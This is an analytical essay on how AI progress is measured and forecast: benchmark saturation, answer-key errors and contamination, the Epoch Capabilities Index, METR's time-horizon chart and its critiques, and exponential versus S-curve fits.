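Someone who looks at the last three rows may conclude that progress is stalling and forecast the next advance too late. Others may see an acceleration in the first three rows. If they extend the latest gain of 23 points a year, they will predict 96 percent in year 4, but the true score is 88.

The ratio of right answers to wrong ones shows progress more clearly than the score does. In this example, the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.7 every year, including the last, when the share of wrong answers falls from 4.7 to 1.8 percent.

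Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, may now be in the steep middle of its logistic curve. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the best model scored 13.4 percent when the test came out in early 2025, and the leader scored 44.7 percent by April 2026. That is a gain of about 1.65 units along the curve's horizontal axis. Two more gains that size would raise the score to about 81 and then 96 percent, so the three gains would be 31, 36 and 15 percentage points.

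### Wrong answer keys

Errors in a test's answer key lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach. Lee reports that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, contain errors, which makes it impossible to score much above 93 percent without cheating. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7 percent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. GPT-4.1 therefore had about three points left to gain, not the almost ten that a reader who assumes a ceiling of 100 would expect.

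A multiple-choice test also has a floor, since guessing among four options gives 25 percent. Epoch AI corrected for both limits in one of its indexes by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the distance between the guessing rate and the ceiling. With this correction, the logistic formula gives an MMLU gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 of 0.39 units if the ceiling is 100 percent, but 0.83 if it is 93.5 percent. If the ceiling were 91 percent, the gain would be 1.8. When scores are close to the ceiling, a small error in estimating it affects the calculated gain more than the difference between the models does.

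Frontier models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. Lee suggests that the differences between them could be random noise, but with about 16,000 questions, chance should move a score by only about half a point. Differences in prompts and other test conditions are a more likely source of error, and adding questions would not remove them.

Faulty scoring affects programming tests too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. According to the report, many of the tasks that models often failed were rejecting working solutions. A forecaster who mistook those failures for a lack of ability would underestimate progress.

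### What a full score leaves out

People make the opposite mistake when they equate a full score with human-level ability in the whole subject. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits benchmark performance into four kinds of ability and compares models with several tiers of human performance. Models have passed every human tier on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but according to the analysis, this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On tests of carrying out tasks, the best models were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026. A forecaster who used the science result to predict when scientific work would be automated would probably have chosen too early a date.

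A full score on a test doesn't mean a model has reached the limit of its ability. Two models that score 98 percent on an easy test may differ enormously on a harder one. A test can also remain useful after models match the human score, because models can continue to differ above it. Akhtar and colleagues therefore define saturation without reference to human performance, and point out that saturation can be good news if the test was a valid measure of the task.

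### How quickly tests fill up

MMLU appeared in 2020, when the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 came within seven points of the ceiling in March 2023, about two and a half years later. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years.

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the error they would expect from chance, which gave a ratio R. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), which is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. The increase in the index with age was not statistically significant, but the 43 percent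 figure shows that even new tests can quickly stop separating the best models.

Models haven't necessarily mastered the nearly half of tests that count as saturated, because the index treats the highest score so far as the ceiling. A test would also count as saturated if five models were bunched around 30 percent. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call such a low plateau stagnation, which a better training method could end.

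The count also depends on how they estimate chance error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90 percent on that test and the fifth-best scores 85, the index is about 0.80, which they class as high saturation. With all 400 questions counted, it is about 0.01. When they repeated their analysis using the full question counts, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same band on the five-band saturation scale.

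### Leaked questions and tests chosen for failure

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so the model can answer them from memory. Suppose three generations of models would score 40, 50 and 60 percent on unseen questions, but the first has seen none of the test, the second a tenth and the third a fifth. If they answer every question they have seen correctly, they will score 40, 55 and 68 percent, an apparent gain of 28 points instead of 20. A forecast based on those scores would overestimate the rate of progress. Scores would also approach 100 percent sooner, and someone could later mistake the resulting plateau for a stall in progress.

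A score well above the ceiling set by a faulty answer key is a warning sign of contamination, because the model must have matched many of the wrong answers. Other cases of contamination are harder to detect. The OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified found that scores increasingly depended on whether models had seen the relevant code repositories in training.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although keeping the questions secret should help. They had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Their study measures how close the top scores are, and top scores can converge on a private test simply because models improve.

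Benchmark designers choose new questions because current models fail them, which makes those models look weaker than they are. For example, a designer might start with 1,000 candidate questions, of which the best model always answers 400 correctly, always fails 400, and gets the other 200 right half the time. The designer tries each question on the model once and keeps those it gets wrong, which are the 400 it always fails and about 100 of the other 200. The model's recorded score on these 500 questions is zero, but if it takes the test again, it will get about 50 right, so its score will rise by about ten percentage points without any improvement in the model.

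Because of this selection, an AI's failure on a new exam is an unreliable sign of a lasting limit. As with emergent abilities, scores near the bottom of the curve don't show how soon they will rise steeply.

### Joining tests with item response theory

Educational testers have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to AI, treating each benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 100 percent:

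score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty varies widely. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that similarly hard questions measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while varied questions cover a wide range with more noise. Adding questions helps in both cases.

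Models run on more than one test make it possible to put the tests on a common scale. Suppose every slope is 1, and an older model scores 88 percent on an easy test and 27 percent on a hard one. It is two units above the easy test and one below the hard test, so the tests are three units apart. A newer model run only on the hard test scores 73 percent, which places it one unit above that test. It is therefore two units above the older model and four above the easy test, where its expected score is 98 percent.

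Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

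The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). The data did not include dates or compute, so the formula did not force capability to rise steadily over time. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, and the median rate was 0.54.

On this scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 unit, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. MMLU could not have shown this, because GPT-4 was already near its ceiling. Many people felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for early models rest on few scores, and suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable.

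The method works poorly for tests that nearly every model fails. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. A forecaster who used those estimates to predict when models would solve the tests would tend to predict dates that are too late.

They also looked for signs that developers were optimising for particular tests. They compared nine benchmarks on which a major developer had published its own results with ten on which none had, all from 2024 or later. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about selective reporting and training for the test, though the comparison would not detect leaks that affected both groups equally.

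### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for the ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent after normalisation to qualify, so one with only scores near 0 or 100 percent is excluded. The current version gives a central estimate and a range of plausible values for each model.

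Two tests from Epoch AI's *Methodology* show how much a benchmark's slope affects how fast progress appears. ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the gain would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI scores might report a sudden acceleration.

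A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. An overall index can therefore give a misleading date for an ability in which the leading model is unusually strong or weak.

### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

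A more basic objection is that these scales have no natural units. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The test scores cannot confirm this, because different scales can fit them equally well.

With every slope set to 1, the formula can be rewritten as

score = S / (S + T), where S = e^C and T = e^D.

S is another measure of the model's capability, and T of the test's difficulty. Capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the original scale become about 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55 on the new one. Both versions predict the same score for every model on every test, but progress that looks steady on the original scale looks exponential on the new one.

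The choice of curve also affects how much extra capability a given gain in score represents. Under the logistic formula, going from 88 to 95 percent on a test takes more than three times as much extra capability as going from 50 to 57. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, under which both gains take the same amount. It fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 percent for the logistic curve.

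Equal steps on the logistic scale have a definite meaning within a single test, where each step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. That factor is the same across tests only if their slopes are equal. For example, ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it as linear than the logarithm of METR's time horizon is, because the ECI draws on more data and more varied tests. More data reduces noise, but the spacing of ECI scores still depends on the chosen curve. The benchmarks also aren't independent samples of useful work, since designers keep adding tests that can separate the latest models. If those tests increasingly reward skills that developers are training hard, the index may rise faster partly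 because its contents have changed. Dropping benchmarks at random cannot rule this out, because the remaining ones come from the same pool.

It may be possible to tie the scale to something outside the tests. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' results, then links it to the time humans need to complete them. A forecaster could then express a step in hours of human work, which is much easier to interpret than ECI points. But someone would still have to decide whether going from one hour to two is as large a gain as going from ten hours to eleven, or from ten to twenty.

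The *FAQ* concedes part of the objection, that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the ECI. For example, when Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

Many useful comparisons don't depend on the scale's units, such as which model is ahead or how many months later a rival reached the same level. The units do affect whether a trend looks straight and whether one model's lead is twice another's. The ECI is therefore good evidence that models kept improving after scores on older tests neared the maximum, but weak evidence of how much more capable they became.

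### A plateau on MMLU in 2024

In April 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plotted MMLU scores for OpenAI's main models in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. Scores rose sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only slightly from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, which had just come out. Marcus called this tentative evidence for diminishing returns.

MMLU was a poor test of whether progress slowed after GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3, but errors in the answer key left its successors only about seven points to gain, so even an enormous improvement in capability would have looked like a plateau.

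But progress really had been slow that year. Epoch AI's ECI, which includes harder tests, puts GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo at 127.6 in April 2024. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so it isn't clear that there was any gain. No other company had moved far ahead either. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record, and Claude 3 Opus then passed it by only 0.3 points. The index wasn't available in April 2024, and its estimates also draw on later tests. But MMLU scores, corrected for guessing and faulty questions, also show a slowdown. By that measure, capability rose at about a third of its earlier yearly rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which was released a month after Marcus's essay.

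The plateau therefore reflected a real slowdown as well as scores nearing the test's maximum. Marcus was right that the year was slow, although his chart would have flattened even if it hadn't been. The mistake was to treat one slow year as evidence of a lasting trend. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, a gain of 15 points in eight months, so anyone who had expected the slow pace to continue soon proved too pessimistic about AI progress.

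## The METR time-horizon chart: what it measures

METR's chart measures models in hours of human work, whereas indexes that combine many benchmarks have no natural units. Forecasters have relied heavily on the chart, though its familiar unit also makes it easy to misread. According to *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, the chart was the main input to the timelines of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that reached millions of people, including the US vice president.

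### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR published the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, later renamed *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The method starts with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and an automatic check of the result. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* quotes two of them. The three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. The eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast, without losing any of its functions.

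Software engineers then attempt the tasks while being timed, typically with about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one engineer one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 29 percent of tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

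Next, each model attempts each task, usually eight times, and passes or fails. The time the model takes doesn't count. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the same logistic curve that the benchmark indexes use, with a task's difficulty measured as the logarithm of t, the time a human takes to do it. The model's time horizon, h, and the slope, β, are fitted to the model's results. The table shows the curve for a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86.

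| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a logarithmic vertical axis, and fits a trend.

METR's first task set had 170 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded it to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short, 157 come from a collection of mostly software tasks called HCAST, and five are research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark.

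### From 50 minutes to a work week

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons grew faster with newer models, and by early 2026 the fitted doubling time was about four months.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It presents results relevant to automating AI research and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the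 2025 rate.

News reports often treat growth in the time horizon as growth in general ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, although only the time horizon had doubled.

### Human hours and running time

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) defines a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50 percent success rate. The paper rejects the common misreading that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. An agent could also run all night on a task that takes a person an hour, without raising its horizon. Anyone who compares the length of that run with the chart will overestimate the agent.

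METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. An engineer who already knows the code may need far less time, so handing the task to a model may save much less than two hours. A forecaster who counts the full two hours will predict economic effects that are too large or too early.

### Half the time is not reliably

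A 50 percent success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. The 2025 paper also reported 80 percent horizons, which were roughly five times shorter. In the table above, a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour reaches 80 percent only on 12-minute tasks. Anyone who treats the 50 percent horizon as the length of work they can safely hand over will expect models to handle long tasks earlier than they can.

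The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve as the 50 percent horizon, so it is not an independent check. The shorter 80 percent horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the curve's slope, so an error in the slope distorts it. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

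The 50 percent success rate is also easy to misread. A one-hour horizon mostly means that a model can do about half of the one-hour tasks, and only to a much lesser extent that it succeeds on half its attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's attempts at a task were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83 percent. A second attempt at the same task will therefore usually raise the chance of success by less than the 25 percentage points that independent attempts would give.

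People also fail long tasks more often than short ones, so measuring models at a fixed success rate can make them look further behind people than they are. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing models with the human success rate at each task length, and says that METR's fixed-reliability trends probably understate progress towards human level. The horizon in the title is about 845,000 years, and the author concedes that such estimates depend heavily on the quality of the human data. The argument is sound in principle, but METR's human data are too limited to support a precise estimate.

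### How exact the estimates are

METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Commenters on *How to game the METR plot* took the width of this interval as a sign of too little data for reliable conclusions. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

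Many readers nevertheless treated the estimate as accurate to the minute. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* argued that the jump could easily be due to chance and that 190 to 210 minutes was more plausible, which would imply a doubling time of five to six months since Claude Opus 4.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. But METR tests all models on the same tasks, so an unrepresentative selection tends to push the estimates for similar models in the same direction. The trend and comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more certain than the models' separate confidence intervals suggest.

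### Errors in level and errors in slope

If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon should be twice as long, which moves the line on the chart up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks, or between earlier and later models.

METR's original analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess, and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated these times as uncertain, which widened the intervals around the models' time horizons by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, as expected if people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

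A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months if horizons double every four months.

ErnestScribbler points out that stronger engineers may have done the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but nobody can test this without more data from METR. Suppose the recorded horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, but the engineers on the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on the one-hour tasks. For engineers of constant skill, the horizon would have risen to 16 hours, or four doublings, so the chart would understate the speed of progress.

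METR's own tests also found larger effects on the level of the time-horizon estimates than on their trend, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was about 12 hours. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, that estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

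A model's 50 percent time horizon can get shorter when its record improves. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length. Removing those failures steepens the curve and shortens the 50 percent horizon.

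Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Most of these changes fall within METR's published intervals. The alternative curves also make the most recent part of the trend slightly less steep, because they lower the estimates for the newest models more than those for older ones.

### Whether the method produces the exponential

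A more serious charge is that the method itself produces the straight line on the logarithmic axis. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) roughly reproduces the line from each model's overall accuracy on HCAST, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope, without using results on individual tasks. shash42 concludes that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. shash42 also complains that 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests.

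Suppose a test has ten tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, and each model solves every task up to some length and no longer ones. Each additional task solved raises accuracy by ten percentage points and doubles the horizon, so if accuracy rises by ten points every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. The critic is therefore right that the chart contains much the same information as a plot of accuracy, and that the exponential shape depends on how the tasks are distributed by the time they take people.

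Accuracy did not have to rise steadily. If models had stopped improving in 2024, the horizon would have stopped growing too. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to calculate a horizon, so its growth over time is an empirical finding. Other curves fitted to the same data also show exponential growth, so the choice of a logistic curve matters little. These points do not establish how far the trend should be extrapolated.

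The point about training is harder to answer. If developers increasingly train their models on work that resembles METR's tasks, the time horizon will grow faster than the models' ability on other work. This would raise the trend's slope as well as its level, and re-analyzing the same tasks could not detect it.

### Equal multiples are unequal steps

On the chart, an increase from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first increase is much easier. They re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating how hard each task is for AI as well as how long it takes people.

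METR's formula assumes that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve instead, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Their two versions of the method predicted success on held-out tasks better than a METR baseline did on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those from the GPT-4 era.

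In the flat range, where longer tasks are only slightly harder, a model that can do three-minute tasks can almost do half-hour ones, so a small improvement greatly lengthens its time horizon. Someone who expected the next tenfold increase to come as easily would have overestimated the rate of progress.

The finding casts less doubt on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore plots ability on software tasks well, but some of its values in minutes are unreliable.

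This problem could return at the top of the chart, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond the longest tasks. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could rise sharply after a modest improvement. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could rise slowly even while models improve as fast as before. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so none can settle whether AI is improving exponentially.

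### Software tasks and other work

The objections that matter most for forecasts concern what the tasks represent. Nguyen and Fithian, whose list of published critiques includes Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026), note that many critics ask whether the tasks resemble real ones, whether one number can describe a model's ability, and whether the time a human takes means the same thing on different tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives the example of chess, which would have produced absurd predictions about AI's horizon in the 1990s. It also cites an estimate that remote work makes up only about 35 percent of tasks in the US economy, and software is a smaller share. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed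 properties of a model.

METR looked at other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates. If both keep doubling every four months, computer use is roughly two years behind software and reasoning. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. For questions about videos, the time a human needs predicted AI success so poorly that a horizon may not be meaningful.

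Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. The 2025 paper reported that models performed much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's blog post announcing the paper, said that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between the trend and real-world impact was unclear.

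The November 2026 update tested judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models may be weaker at tasks that need judgement because reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. These results suggest that a model that can do a work week of software tasks may not be able to do a work week of research.

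*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest quantitative case for a gap between the chart and real work. It compares horizons at 80 percent success with data from OpenAI and Google on how models perform inside those companies. For the best models of September 2026, Naam calculates an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, while the internal data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Comparing the same models narrows the gap to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart, which would be an objection to the chart's slope as well as to the relevance of its tasks.

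Naam, not METR, produced the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, so errors in that conversion add to the apparent gap. Naam acknowledges the objection that real work also includes tasks nobody could complete as written. If 15 percent of a company's tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 percent of all tasks. On the curve in the earlier table, this requirement shortens the horizon from 12 minutes to 2.4.

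A few impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of five, but probably not a factor of 33 or more. Naam's evidence supports the claim that the gap is large, but doesn't establish its exact size. A forecaster who reads METR's horizon as the length of ordinary work that models can do will expect automation too early.

### When models outrun the longest tasks

The January 2026 set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. Once a model passes most of these, its 50 percent point lies near or beyond the end of the data, so the estimate depends on a few results and the shape of the curve.

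Suppose 20 tasks each take people 16 hours, and METR estimates a model's horizon from these alone, with the slope of 0.86 used above. The horizon is about 26 hours for a model that passes 12 tasks, 43 hours for one that passes 14, and 205 hours for one that passes 18, so two or three lucky passes can look like several months of progress.

The time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark. Cotra still took the result as a reason to revise a forecast made less than two months earlier.

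Errors near the long end of the scale mostly make the newest models look too strong. According to METR's analysis, about 80 percent of experts' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true value, and the longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates. METR's tentative correction lowers the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowers these horizons by 10 to 15 percent. Readers who use the uncorrected figures will therefore tend to predict later advances slightly too early.

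Running out of tasks can also hide progress. METR stopped adding new models to the original chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026. Anyone who saw no new points on that chart in the autumn could have concluded that progress had stalled, but the November update shows the horizon still growing.

Longer tasks solve the problem only for a while. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* predicts that creating them and timing people on them will become exponentially harder. The results would also become less meaningful, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and other things that a self-contained test leaves out. Alternatives include AI judges of task difficulty and data from ordinary use, but many of these measures would not be in human hours, so forecasters could not add the results directly to the existing chart.

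## Fitting curves to progress over time: exponentials, S-curves and trend breaks

Even with a perfect measure of ability, a forecaster would have to choose which curve to extend. METR reported that an exponential explained 98 percent of the variation in its time horizons on a logarithmic scale, but other curves fit the same points about as well and lead to very different forecasts.

### Two curves that agree until the bend

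An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out almost identical to an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. It is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

Suppose the best time horizon is one minute in year 0 and at first doubles about every six months. An exponential keeps doubling at that rate forever, while an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes slows as it approaches the ceiling. The formula for this S-curve is 1,000 × 4^t / (1,000 + 4^t), where t is the time in years.

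| Year | Exponential (minutes) | S-curve (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 60 |
| 4 | 256 | 204 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 804 |

After three years, the exponential and the S-curve are only 6 percent apart. That gap would be too small to detect, given that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20. Even in year 5, just after the S-curve's inflection, a twofold gap would fit easily inside one model's interval. Combining results from several models would narrow the uncertainty, but it takes time for that many models to be released.

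The early data also barely constrain the height of the ceiling. Raising it from 1,000 minutes to 10,000 changes the S-curve's value in year 3 only from 60 minutes to 63.6. The fitted ceiling therefore depends mostly on the last few points, and if one or two of them happen to be low, the fit will put the ceiling not far above them.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

METR considered an S-curve in its 2025 paper but found that the inflection lay far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) disputed this. It fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and put the inflection at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, so typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

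Errors measured in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models, so that win is less decisive than it looks. METR's horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A curve that gives GPT-4 10 minutes adds 25 to the sum of squared errors, while one that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only 10 percent adds about 300. If the errors are squared on a logarithmic scale instead, the GPT-4 miss counts about 53 times as much as the other. A 71-minute miss on one recent model would be enough to produce the exponential's entire error.

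METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, then compared both curves by their errors in minutes. An exponential fitted in the same way as the S-curve would have scored better than 340. The S-curve also had three adjustable numbers, while the exponential had two.

Another result in the paper shows how much it matters what a model is fitted to. Ge and colleagues built a second model in which a system's horizon depends on the ability of its base model multiplied by a boost from reasoning. The error was 204 when both parts followed S-curves and 2,875 when both were exponentials. But the exponential version could have had an error of about 340, because it can copy METR's curve almost exactly if the boost from reasoning shrinks to nearly nothing. It did far worse because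 the researchers had fitted it to AI models' passes and failures on individual tasks, not to horizons in minutes.

The second model contains a useful idea. Ge and colleagues proved that if progress is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, it keeps growing until the last inflection point and then levels off. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of technologies that each eventually stop producing gains. In their account, larger models and more data drove growth first, and reasoning became the main driver as those gains faded. Continued growth would need another breakthrough of similar size.

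In the simplified version used for the proof, however, the growth rate falls each time one technology matures. With five technologies, growth is fastest at the start, when all five are improving, and slowest when only one still is. But growth in METR's horizons sped up, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four. The proof shows how a plateau could follow years of rapid growth, but it does not explain this speedup.

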